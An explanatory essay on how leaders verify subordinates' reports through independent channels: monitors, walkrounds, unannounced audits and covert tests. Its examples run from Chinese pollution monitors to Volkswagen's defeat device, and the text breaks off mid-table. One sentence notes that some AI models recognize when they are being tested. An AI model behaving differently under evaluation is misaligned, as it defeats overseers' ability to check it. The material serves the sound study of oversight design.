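# How leaders check what their subordinates report: independent reporting channels from royal inspectors to AI-staffed organizations

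## Why leaders need a second source, and what kinds exist

A verification channel gives a leader information about subordinates' work without relying on those subordinates' own reports. It operates alongside the regular channel, in which each level reports to the one above. Rulers, generals and company managers have set up verification channels for at least 2,500 years, from the inspectors ancient kings sent into the provinces to the cord that lets a factory worker halt an assembly line. Organizations that hand work to AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction) now need them too.

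Leaders who rely on the regular channel judge subordinates by reports those subordinates write. A plant manager who reports a late delivery supplies the evidence for his own reprimand. The economist Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials inevitably distort what they pass upward, and that under many common conditions the distortions add up from level to level instead of cancelling out. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

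Downs offered this as a hypothesis without data, but China's campaign against air pollution later supplied some. City governments controlled the pollution readings, and the central government judged city leaders partly by them. When the central government switched to automatic monitors, *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after the switch in each city. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. The air would hardly have worsened overnight in so many cities, so the earlier reports must have been too low. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the study covered 654 stations in 123 cities. The estimated jump was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities, though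 statistically clear in only 33 cities. That pattern fits widespread underreporting better than underreporting by a few cities.

A leader who depends on subordinates for information keeps the right to decide but loses much of the control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and actual control real authority, which they trace to who holds the information. Downs argued that duplicate channels and ways to bypass middle levels are useful, even though they look wasteful, because without them leaders cannot tell how much the official channel distorts information.

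### Checkers, and how they go wrong

A checker is a person, office or system that verifies what subordinates report. A leader who uses one still depends on other people's reports, because the checker reports too. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Tirole (1985) analyzed this problem with three parties: a worker who makes pieces, an owner who sees only that the pieces arrive, and an engineer who samples them and tells the owner how many are faulty.

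Suppose first that the owner can see everything that passes between the engineer and the worker. The owner can then pay the engineer a flat wage whatever the sample shows, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and can safely tie the worker's pay to the engineer's count. Now suppose that the two can trade favours secretly. The worker gains if the engineer reports fewer faults, and can share that gain with the engineer. In Tirole's most extreme case, the engineer always understates the faults, and the owner would do just as well without an engineer. The owner does better if he eventually learns something about the true quality and can base the engineer's pay on it.

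The worker and the engineer have engaged in *collusion*, an agreement, spoken or tacit, between checker and checked to hide something from the leader. Cash is a poor way to pay for collusion because it leaves evidence, and Tirole's examples, which he calls casual, are more often favours. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet shop, and defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between a checker who looks and then misstates the result and one who takes a payment to stop looking. In the second case, anyone who later audits the checker has no suppressed finding to discover.

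*Capture* is slower and needs no bargain. The checker gradually comes to serve the interests of those it checks, as when a regulator becomes an advocate for its industry. The usual protection against both is *independence*. A checker is independent to the extent that the people whose work it examines cannot appoint, pay, punish or silence it, or withhold information from it.

Formally independent monitors can still collude with the officials they check, as the next stage of the Chinese reform suggests. Automatic monitors had ended the simple falsifying of numbers, but city bureaus still ran the stations, and some officials sprayed water near the sensors or stuffed cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began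 giving other business to the firm that monitored them. The probability that a city had awarded its own monitor a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent, and the rise came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such contracts, the stations' pollution readings fell but satellite readings did not. By a rough calculation, collusion in those cities undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's gains.

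Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, questions the inference from contract to collusion. The satellite data come in squares of about 10 kilometres, so they could miss dirty activity that had moved only a few kilometres away from a station, and a city might hire the firm already working there because it is convenient. Yang also notes that the reform made cheating more expensive, since a bureau that once cheated for free must now award a real contract. That seems right, and it would make the reform a partial success. But outright collusion did occur. In the city of Linfen in 2018, the authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm, over blocked inlets and sprayed sensors.

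### Four questions to ask of any channel

Anyone setting up or judging a verification channel can start with four questions: who looks, what can they see, whom do they tell, and what happens next?

*Who looks* is mostly a question about independence. An instrument that the local office can switch off gives the leader little more than another report from that office. In the United States, local governments run air monitors whose readings are used in judging their own compliance. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with expected bad air, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. They also found that one monitor in Jersey City had a sampling rate 33 percent lower on days with a pollution alert.

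*What a second source can observe* limits what the check can improve. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that after China installed automatic monitors, pollution fell by 3.2 percent close to them compared with areas farther away. Local governments cleaned up near the monitors, which they could do without falsifying any data.

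*Whom the checkers tell* determines who can suppress a finding. A checker who reports to the manager of the office under inspection has become part of the regular channel. Reporting only to the leader is better, though not always enough, because some leaders will suppress findings they asked for. Downs observed that top officials know how much of their organization's behaviour makes no sense given its stated goals, and therefore fear thorough investigation by outsiders.

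*What happens next* covers the inquiry, the correction, the penalty and the protection of whoever spoke up, as well as the decisions that a false report leads to. Fisman and colleagues found that after cities signed contracts with their monitors, air pollution enforcement fell against firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms farther away. Good readings gave city leaders less reason to act against polluters.

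Existing channels differ considerably on these questions. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) drew the literature's best-known contrast, between police patrols, in which the overseer looks for problems, and fire alarms, in which the overseer waits for someone affected to report one. In the table below, the last two kinds are fire alarms, and direct letters from officials fall somewhere between patrols and alarms.

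| Kind of channel | Who looks | What they can see | Whom they tell | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader visits | The leader | Whatever is on view that day | Nobody; the leader learns first-hand | The leader can act on the spot |
| Inspectors arrive unannounced or test in secret | Inspectors or disguised testers | Normal conditions, unless word leaks | The office that sent them | A grade, a correction or a penalty |
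| Trusted envoys go | A person close to the leader | What their rank and time allow | The leader | The leader questions or overrules the local chief |
| Officials write to the leader directly | Officials at many posts | What they meet in their own work | The leader, past their superiors | The leader compares accounts and replies |
| Several bodies cover the same ground | Two or more separate offices | The same matter through different sources | The leader, each on its own | The leader looks into disagreements |
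| A standing office inspects | Permanent professional staff | Records and people that its mandate opens | The head, and often an outside body | Recommendations, which managers may ignore |
| People below complain | Anyone who meets the problem | Daily practice, from inside | A complaints office | An inquiry, if the office takes the case |
| Workers may stop the work | The worker at the task | A fault as it appears | The supervisor nearby | A repair before work goes on |

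### What counts as working

Four measures of success apply to every row. The first is misreporting found, the number of false reports that the check exposes. This count means little on its own, because nobody knows how many false reports there were in total.

Misreporting deterred is the number of false reports that people would have sent without a check but did not. It may well be the larger benefit, but it is harder to observe because measuring it requires comparing different periods or places. Claims about it often rest on very little evidence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the use of lie detectors to screen staff in US security agencies, judged a deterrent effect likely but found strikingly little scientific evidence on what produces one.

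A false accusation occurs when a checker wrongly marks an honest report or an honest person as suspect. The harm extends well beyond the person accused. A commission on FBI security, quoted by the National Research Council, recalled that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in practice suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly.

Finally, checking requires salaries for the checkers, takes up the time of the people who answer them, and delays other work. These burdens tend to grow. One of Downs's laws is that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another.

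These measures conflict with one another. An inspectorate may find nothing because fear of inspection keeps everyone honest, because its inspectors are inattentive, or because it is controlled by the people it inspects. Leaders can't tell which from the number of findings alone.

### A worked example: 1,000 reports

Suppose a leader receives 1,000 reports in a year and 50 of them are false. A checker reads them all, catches 60 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags 4 percent of the true ones. Most managers would consider this checker decent.

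| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| True reports | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 68 flags, or 44 percent, are correct. There are 950 true reports and only 50 false ones, so wrongly flagging 4 percent of the true reports produces 38 flags, while catching 60 percent of the false ones produces 30.

The flags are still very useful. A leader who investigated reports at random would open 20 inquiries for each false report found, while one who follows the flags opens between two and three. But the leader should not punish anyone on a flag alone, because that would punish 38 honest authors along with 30 dishonest ones, and everyone else in the organization would learn that honesty does not protect them. A flag should lead to a second check by a different method, and any penalty should depend on the result.

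Real screening can be much worse than this. The National Research Council describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, and a test set to catch 16 of the 20. Even if the test were more accurate than the council expected polygraphs to be in the field, it would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees, so only about one in a hundred of the flagged employees would be a violator. The council therefore endorsed the rule that no agency should act against an employee on a polygraph result alone.

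The main reason for the gap between 44 percent and one percent is the base rate, the share of reports that are false (or people who are guilty) before anyone checks. With the same checker and the same error rates, a flag would be right 94 percent of the time if 500 of the 1,000 reports were false, but only 7 percent of the time if five were. The council found that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or the strictness of its threshold. Making the checker more suspicious does not help here, because at any given accuracy, catching more false reports means flagging more true ones.

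A checker is therefore more useful where there is already some reason for doubt. Checking fewer people without such a reason helps less. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* records that the US department cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. A smaller programme wrongly flags fewer people in total. But as the council had observed of a similar proposal for the FBI, each flag is as likely to be wrong as before unless the smaller group contains a larger share of offenders.

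A checker who deters false reports can appear to be getting worse at the job. Suppose deterrence halves the number of false reports, from 50 to 25. With the same skill as before, the checker now makes 15 correct flags and 39 wrong ones, so 28 percent of flags are right. The office does worse on the first measure and has a lower ratio of correct flags to wrong ones, even though the reports themselves became more truthful that year.

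Passed reports need some checking too, because a pass doesn't prove that a report is true. In the original example, 20 of the 932 passed reports are false, about one in 47, compared with one in 20 before the check. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among officials that anyone who passed a polygraph was cleared, and thought this belief dangerous. Robert Hanssen, who spied inside the FBI for years, might easily have passed a series of such tests. A leader who wants to know how many false reports pass needs to check a random sample of the passed reports closely. In a sample of 100, about two would be false.

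## Going to see for oneself: shop-floor visits, skip-level meetings and open doors

A leader who doubts a report can go and look. Going in person avoids relying on an inspector who might collude with the people being inspected. But leaders can visit only a few places, and the people they meet know who they are and will still work for their own managers after the visit.

### Visiting the place where people do the work

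Toyota expects its managers to look at a problem where it arose before deciding what to do about it. The company calls this *genchi genbutsu*, roughly "actual place, actual thing", and calls the place itself the *gemba*. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) describes a gemba walk, in which managers go to where the work happens, observe the process and talk with the employees.

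By watching the work, leaders can see things that staff have stopped noticing and so leave out of their reports. In one hospital that Tucker and Singer studied, the room where nurses prepared medicines was too small for two to work at once, so patients waited longer. The chief operating officer called it a little thing, but said it looked different once "you actually see them doing the process". The hospital moved the work to a larger room.

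*Management by walking around* is looser. It began at the computer company Hewlett-Packard, where bosses often dropped by employees' workstations to chat about their work, according to The Economist's *Why it's more important than ever for bosses to leave their desks*. The management writer Tom Peters popularized it in the 1980s. The visits often have no agenda, so the leader may hear about matters that no reporting form covers. But a manager can also spend years visiting the same few friendly people.

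Hospitals have formalized these visits, usually calling them leadership rounds. *Patient Safety Policy in Long-Term Care* describes the original version, in which senior executives visited a ward or laboratory for about an hour every week with a patient safety manager, a quality director, pharmacists and a research assistant. They talked with staff in an open area so that others could see them. This makes the executives' interest visible, but a nurse may not want to describe a colleague's mistake to half a dozen officials in public.

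The questions leaders ask also matter. At a Houston teaching hospital, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, had executives ask about recent near misses and ways the system regularly failed staff. Such questions are harder to answer with "everything's fine". The executives also promised to keep comments confidential and to hold nobody accountable for revealing an error.

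Rounds can reveal problems that written reports leave out. *A scoping review of the impact of organisational factors on providers* describes an Iranian hospital where five years of rounds revealed concerns about the working environment that its error reports could not capture. Staff file an error report after something has gone wrong, so a cramped room may go unreported until then.

A visit checks a report only if the leader compares the two. The simplest way is to read the latest report beforehand, pick a few statements that the leader can check by looking, and ask to see those things first.

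### Meeting the subordinates of one's subordinates

In a *skip-level meeting*, employees meet with a leader above their direct supervisor. The leader can learn how the supervisor treats people and whether the supervisor has passed on their bad news. Many companies hold such meetings, but *Being Bypassed*, a study of the managers who are skipped, describes the practice as inconsistent and the research on it as scarce.

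There is more research on how employees decide whether to speak. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large technology company. They chose units that differed sharply in a company survey about speaking up. Earlier work had concentrated on immediate supervisors and distant top management, but Detert and Treviño found that leaders two to five levels above an employee also affected whether speaking up seemed safe or worthwhile. Employees therefore come to a skip-level meeting already holding a view of whether the leader wants bad news. We cannot tell from the interviews how much more employees would disclose to such a leader than to their own boss.

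Whom the leader meets makes a large difference. Suppose a director has 64 people two levels down, six of whom know that a project is far behind schedule. Each of the six would have a 50% chance of mentioning it.

| Whom the director meets | Time at 30 minutes each | Chance of hearing about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people picked by the manager, who avoids the six | 5 hours | 0 percent |
| Ten people picked at random | 5 hours | 39 percent |
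| All 64 | 32 hours | 98 percent |

The last figure is too optimistic if all six fear the same manager, because then they will probably all stay silent. But meeting everyone also makes it hard for the manager to work out who talked.

An employee's direct manager should know about skip-level meetings but usually should not attend them, because his presence discourages criticism of his work. A manager who discovers the meetings afterwards may take them for an investigation and start looking for the informant. If the leader issues orders on the spot, employees will learn to go around their manager whenever they dislike a decision. It is safer for the leader to raise the issue with the manager without naming anyone, ask for his account, and check later what changed.

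### Why open doors go unused

Under an *open-door policy*, any employee may take a concern to a leader, going past the direct supervisor if necessary. The policy takes almost no effort to announce, but unlike a visit, it relies on employees to approach the leader, who therefore hears only from those willing to come.

The survey by Thomas and colleagues suggests that one reason many do not is that they doubt it would do any good. Among nurses in the comparison group who had taken no part in the executives' rounds, 90 percent said they knew the proper channels for questions about patient safety. Only 61 percent thought management would act on their safety suggestions, and 54 percent thought senior leaders listened to them and cared about their concerns. This evidence is indirect, because the survey did not cover who had actually gone to a leader.

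Employees who bypass their supervisor also risk retaliation. The supervisor may resent it, and usually has more say than the leader over the employee's next shift or appraisal. Partly for this reason, some organizations add an ombuds office outside the line of command. A lack of visitors does not show that all is well, because employees may stay away out of fear as well as contentment.

### The hospital trial

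Leaders' visits to hospital wards are better tested than the other practices, and the largest trial had a discouraging result. Tucker and Singer randomly selected 92 American hospitals, then randomly chose 24 of them for an 18-month programme that began in January 2005. The plan called for four senior managers to visit each work area, such as an emergency department or an intensive care unit, and each spend 30 minutes to two hours watching a different person or process. Managers were also to hold an open meeting with the staff about safety. A smaller group then reviewed the problems, decided which to tackle and assigned responsibility for them.

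Twenty of the 24 hospitals completed the programme, with 58 work areas among them, according to the methods section. The abstract gives 19 hospitals, possibly because the main analysis left out two work areas with missing financial data. It compared the remaining 56 areas with 138 areas of the same types in 48 control hospitals.

Nurses rated, on a five-point scale, whether quality and safety were improving. The average in the programme areas fell from 3.78 to 3.69 after the programme, a change that could easily be chance, while the control areas stayed at 3.8. After Tucker and Singer adjusted for starting scores, hospital size and other differences, the programme areas did 0.17 points worse than the controls, a statistically significant difference. Changes in individual areas ranged from a fall of 2.25 points to a rise of 1.33.

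Managers visited 91 percent of the areas, so neglect of the visits does not explain the result. The average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that the programme raised expectations that the hospitals then failed to meet. In one emergency department, the manager spent the whole staff meeting ranking problems by priority. The department solved none of them, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. Another hospital would not authorize work on a problem until a committee had validated it, and its emergency department's rating fell from 4.3 to 2.0.

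Two comparisons within the programme fit this account. Nurses' ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, but solving the most serious problems made no detectable difference. Ratings also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems.

The account is plausible, but the data only partly support it. If inaction had caused the decline, areas that acted on more of their problems should have done better, but the correlation between the share acted on and the change in ratings was only 0.08. The finding about easy problems comes from the 24 areas that ranked their problems, and the hospitals chose which problems to solve. The visits may also have made nurses notice faults they had grown used to, which would lower their ratings even if nothing had become worse.

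The result is less discouraging for a leader who wants information, because the programme produced a list of 1,245 safety problems. Nobody tested how many of these the managers already knew about from ordinary reports, so the trial doesn't show how well the visits work as a check on those reports. The hospitals also declined to share their incident figures, so the trial relies on what nurses thought.

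### Rounds with feedback

The smaller Houston trial had found no overall effect either. Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 11 of 23 hospital units to receive three visits, about four weeks apart. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units scored their safety climate at 78.3 out of 100, against 77.9 in the other units. Nurses who had taken part in a visit scored it at 81.0, compared with 74.9 for nurses in the comparison units who had not. Attendance was voluntary, so nurses who already thought well of management may have been more likely to come.

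Later research looked at whether staff learn the results of the rounds. Sexton, Adair and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Feedback Following Leadership Walkrounds is Associated with Better Patient Safety Culture*, analysed 16,797 survey responses from 31 Michigan hospitals. About a third of respondents said rounds took place where they worked, and about a quarter had received feedback on risks the rounds had reduced. The work settings with the most feedback scored 15 to 27 percent higher on safety culture than those with the least, and their staff reported less burnout.

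This does not show that feedback caused the difference. The low-feedback group includes both places where leaders visited but never reported back and places that no leader visited. As Sexton and colleagues acknowledge, leaders may also prefer to visit units where they feel comfortable, and those may be the well-run ones. Five of the paper's authors worked for the company that administers the survey. Still, telling people what happened to their complaint takes little effort, and Tucker and Singer's worst cases suggest that not doing so is harmful.

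Little is known about whether leadership walkarounds benefit patients. Only one of the 12 studies reviewed in *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes* (Foster and Mazur, 2023) assessed clinical results, according to AONL's *Leadership walkarounds improve operational, cultural outcomes*.

Visits can also help for reasons unrelated to checking. *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around* (Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran, 2019) reports a field experiment at a Latin American bank in which branches' sales productivity rose by ten percent around the time of a manager's visit. One of the researchers, whom Newman quotes in *The Value of MBWA for Students to Consider*, attributes the gain to motivation rather than monitoring. The gain also means that a visiting manager may see a branch performing better than it normally does.

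### How failure shows

A run of visits that brings up only easy problems is a warning sign. In the hospital areas that ranked their problems, staff rated only about 36 percent as easy to solve. Fixing the easy problems first is sensible and may persuade people that speaking up is worth the trouble. But if nobody has mentioned understaffing or a bad manager after several rounds, they are probably still holding back.

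Leaders should also check who put each problem on the list. In one emergency department in Tucker and Singer's trial, 13 of the 22 problems were managers' own audit items, such as unwashed hands and an unlocked cabinet, and nine of the remedies were to "educate staff". The visit had mostly collected management's existing complaints about the nurses. The department's rating fell from 2.9 to 1.9.

Middle managers who know a visit is coming can brief their staff. The signs are fairly easy to spot: several people use the same phrases, the manager has chosen who will be available, or staff glance at the manager before answering. The Houston executives arranged their visits with unit managers in advance and came only in the daytime. A leader can make briefing harder by picking names from the staff list on arrival, asking to see the most recent case instead of a chosen example, and sometimes coming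 at night. These precautions will not work if the whole site has staged a scene.

Leaders also should not judge their visits by asking staff about them face to face. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital*, a study covering 2023 to 2025, relied partly on ratings that staff gave the rounds while leaders were present, and acknowledges that politeness may have raised those ratings.

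The clearest sign of failure is a growing list of problems on which nobody acts. The leader can track this with a log of each problem, who is responsible for it, and when the person who raised it got an answer. A refusal with a reason counts as an answer. If the unanswered share keeps rising, the organization is asking for more than it can handle, and Tucker and Singer advise building up the capacity to act before soliciting more suggestions. Many programmes end before they reach that point. Of the seven hospitals that attempted rounds in Frankel, Grillo and Pittman's *Revealing and resolving patient safety defects* (2008), only two carried them through. Faults that cannot wait for the next visit need a quicker route, such as the andon cord that a factory worker can pull to stop the line.

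## Inspections that cannot be prepared for: unannounced visits and covert tests

Officials who know when a visitor will come and what route they will take can prepare a *staged display*, a scene that misrepresents normal conditions. The visitor then leaves with first-hand evidence for a false report. To prevent this, a leader can send inspectors without warning or use a *covert test*, in which the people tested do not know that the case is a test.

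### Two famous displays

The best-known staged display is mostly legend. In 1787 Catherine the Great travelled along the Dnieper and on to Crimea to see the southern provinces that Prince Grigory Potemkin governed for her. According to the story, Potemkin lined the river with painted village fronts and moved the same peasants and herds ahead of her by night. Georg von Helbig, a Saxon diplomat who was not on the journey, spread the story in a biography of Potemkin published in the 1790s.

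Most historians now reject the story of the sham villages. Rumours of them circulated before Catherine reached the region, and the foreign diplomats who travelled with her saw real towns and a real fleet at Sevastopol. Historians do accept that Potemkin dressed up the route with fresh paint, triumphal arches and cheering crowds. The Prince de Ligne, one of the guests, called the tale of cardboard villages ridiculous. But he also explored on foot, and wrote that some of the new towns had streets without houses and houses without roofs. The empress could not explore that way, so she had to believe that the towns she had paid for were finished.

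Danish officials pressed for a visit to Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp for Jews in the occupied Czech lands, because the Germans had deported more than 450 Jews there from Denmark. The SS agreed to a date in June 1944 and spent months preparing what the visitors would see. They made prisoners paint houses, plant gardens and build a playground and a music pavilion. In May they deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz so that the ghetto would look less crowded.

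On 23 June SS officers escorted Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and two Danish officials along a fixed route through the Theresienstadt ghetto. Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, had to pose as its mayor. Rossel reported that Theresienstadt looked much like an ordinary provincial town and that the Germans did not send its inhabitants elsewhere. In fact, the Germans had already deported tens of thousands, and that autumn they sent more than 18,000 others to Auschwitz and murdered most of them. When the film-maker Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979, Rossel stood by his report and complained that no prisoner had slipped him a note.

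Rossel had treated the absence of complaints as evidence, although he could neither choose his route nor speak to anyone alone, and a prisoner who complained would have remained in the hands of the SS after he left. An inspector working under such conditions should at least state them at the top of the report, including which areas were closed to the inspector, who chose the people interviewed, and who stood by while they talked.

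### Announced, unannounced or random

When an inspection is announced, the inspector sees what the site can do when it tries. An unannounced inspector is more likely to see an ordinary day, but is also more likely to lose time because the records aren't ready or the right staff are away, such as the one person who understands the accounts.

Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends its surveyors without warning every 18 to 36 months, so a hospital visited last month can relax for well over a year. If every month in that window is equally likely, the chance of a visit in the next month is one in 18 when the window opens and rises to one in six when six months remain. A leader could instead draw lots every month, giving each hospital a one in 27 chance. The average gap would stay the same and a visit could come in any month,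 but about 10 percent of hospitals would go five years without one. Setting a maximum gap would prevent such long waits, but would make visits easier to predict as the limit approached.

Sometimes a leader gets better results by announcing the check. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with government money. After the government had awarded the money but before building began, he told 283 randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The auditors were to present their findings at an open village meeting. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4 percent.

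He then needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. Without telling the villagers in advance, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The team also collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the resulting cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals any, so his team built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

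In villages that did not expect an audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that did. The estimated effect depends somewhat on the statistical method. Olken's estimates for the road alone range from 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and the lowest could be due to chance. With culverts and retaining walls included, the estimates are consistently around nine points. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468.

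The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement, since villages that auditors had already visited during construction did about as well as those they visited only afterwards. The warning came early enough to change what people built, and a village cannot easily put missing rock back under a finished road the night before an inspection, as a hospital can clean a ward. Olken did not compare announced audits with surprise ones, so we do not know which would have deterred more.

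We also don't know how long the effect would last, because the experiment covered only one project per village. Olken warns that officials who meet the same auditors repeatedly may find it easier to bribe them. Some officials had already adjusted to the audits, which covered the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it, while 30 percent of households overall had such work. The auditors reported some fault in 90 percent of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or a skipped procedure. They rarely found proof of theft, which may help explain why almost a fifth of the money still disappeared.

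The Joint Commission's unannounced surveys had a clearly temporary effect on patient deaths. Research led by Michael Barnett used data from 2008 to 2012 to compare Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an unannounced survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

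The difference is small, but across the 244,787 patients admitted in survey weeks it would amount to about 290 fewer deaths, with a range of uncertainty from about 25 to 540. When the researchers reshuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, they almost never found a drop as large. They could not find out what staff did differently. Rates of a common hospital infection and several other complications did not change significantly. The researchers suggested that doctors concentrate better when someone is watching, which Barnett compared to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

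If he is right, the surveyors were seeing slightly better care than patients normally got, even though nobody had warned the hospitals. Staff know about an unannounced inspection as soon as the inspectors walk in. Inspectors who want to see normal conditions should spend the first hour on the evidence that will change soonest, and leave the files until later.

### Testing in disguise

A covert test removes even that first hour's notice. The leader picks a rule for staff, invents an ordinary case it covers, and decides in advance what counts as a failure. A tester then presents the case at a randomly chosen place and time and immediately afterwards writes down what happened. Shops and banks hire *mystery shoppers* to do this. If a chain's managers report that cashiers always ask young customers for proof of age, the chain can send a 19-year-old to buy a bottle of wine and see whether the cashier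 asks.

*TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015) cites an ABC News report that undercover agents carried fake weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners at American airports in 67 of 70 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample, the screeners' detection rate was probably between 1 and 12 percent. The inspector general's report on the tests was not public, so outsiders could not tell how the testers chose the airports or hid the weapons.

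The result of a covert test can depend on how skilled the testers are at hiding things. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, had told Congress that testers know the agency's protocols and, as ABC News quoted him, can conceal items in ways that "not even the best terrorists would be able to do". John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, could answer this objection when he reported on tests at eight airports in September 2015. According to Techdirt's *TSA*, he said that the testers had no special knowledge or training and that the results were consistent across every airport. Both kinds of tester are useful, because an expert shows what a well-prepared attacker could do and an amateur shows what almost anyone could. The leader has to decide beforehand which of these to test, or the people who failed will say it was the wrong test.

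Roth blamed the equipment and procedures as well as human error, according to The Washington Times (2015). Retraining screeners would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. The TSA already knew about the problem, because its own covert tests had produced similar results, Roth told Congress, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The outside test added pressure to the agency. The secretary of homeland security demanded a detailed briefing, and the TSA's acting head lost his job.

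The pressure led to fewer fixes than one might expect. When inspectors tested checkpoints again in 2017, screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time, and a source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark". We can't say whether that was an improvement on the earlier 67 failures in 70 tests without knowing whether the tests were equally hard. In 2015 the TSA had set up a process for fixing the weaknesses its own testers found. Four years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the process had not yet resolved any of them, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. GAO attributed this partly to the agency's failure to set time frames or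 milestones. More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the agency had left the findings of another classified round of tests unanswered for five months.

GAO also runs its own covert tests by applying for benefits on behalf of people who do not exist. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes a recent round. The federal government subsidizes private health insurance for people who buy it through an official marketplace and meet income and other conditions. GAO invented 20 applicants and, in October 2024, submitted applications for four of them, two on the marketplace's website and two by telephone through insurance brokers. It used Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. Investigators behaved like ordinary applicants and made counterfeit documents from publicly available materials to use when the test required them.

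The marketplace approved all four. It told one applicant that it had verified their income from submitted documents, although GAO had submitted none. For 2025, GAO applied for all 20 but dropped one application when the broker stopped responding. The marketplace approved the other 19 and later cancelled one for lack of proof of citizenship. In September 2025, 18 invented people still had insurance, costing the government more than $10,000 a month.

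GAO stresses that these results cannot be generalized to real enrollees. Its investigators proved that a false application can succeed, but their test could not show how many people submit one. GAO therefore also searched the enrolment records. It found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers with over a year's worth of subsidized coverage in 2023, and one number that appeared on more than 125 policies. Typing errors explain some of these, and the 29,000 are only 0.21 percent of the numbers in use. The search gives a rough idea of how often people may be getting coverage through the weakness that the covert test exposed.

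### When the subject recognizes the test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests. American regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and the driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the laboratory test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

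Researchers exposed this by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to show European regulators that clean diesels were possible. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulators then ran their own tests. Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that did not solve the problem, and admitted the truth only in September 2015. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

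A standard test lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it is easy to recognize because it is always the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by telling manufacturers that it might also test cars under other normal driving conditions. Covert tests have a similar problem, since cashiers soon learn what mystery shoppers ask for, and some AI models recognize when they are being tested. The most useful precaution is to measure the same thing in normal use as well and check whether the two results differ.

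### How many tests are enough

Suppose staff mishandle 10 percent of cases. A single test has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and two tests have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, chance. With 22 tests, the chance falls to 0.9²², or about 10 percent, so the leader has about a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| If this share of cases fails | Tests needed for a 90 percent chance of seeing a failure | Clean tests needed to rule out this rate or a higher one, at 95 percent confidence |
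|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 | 5 |
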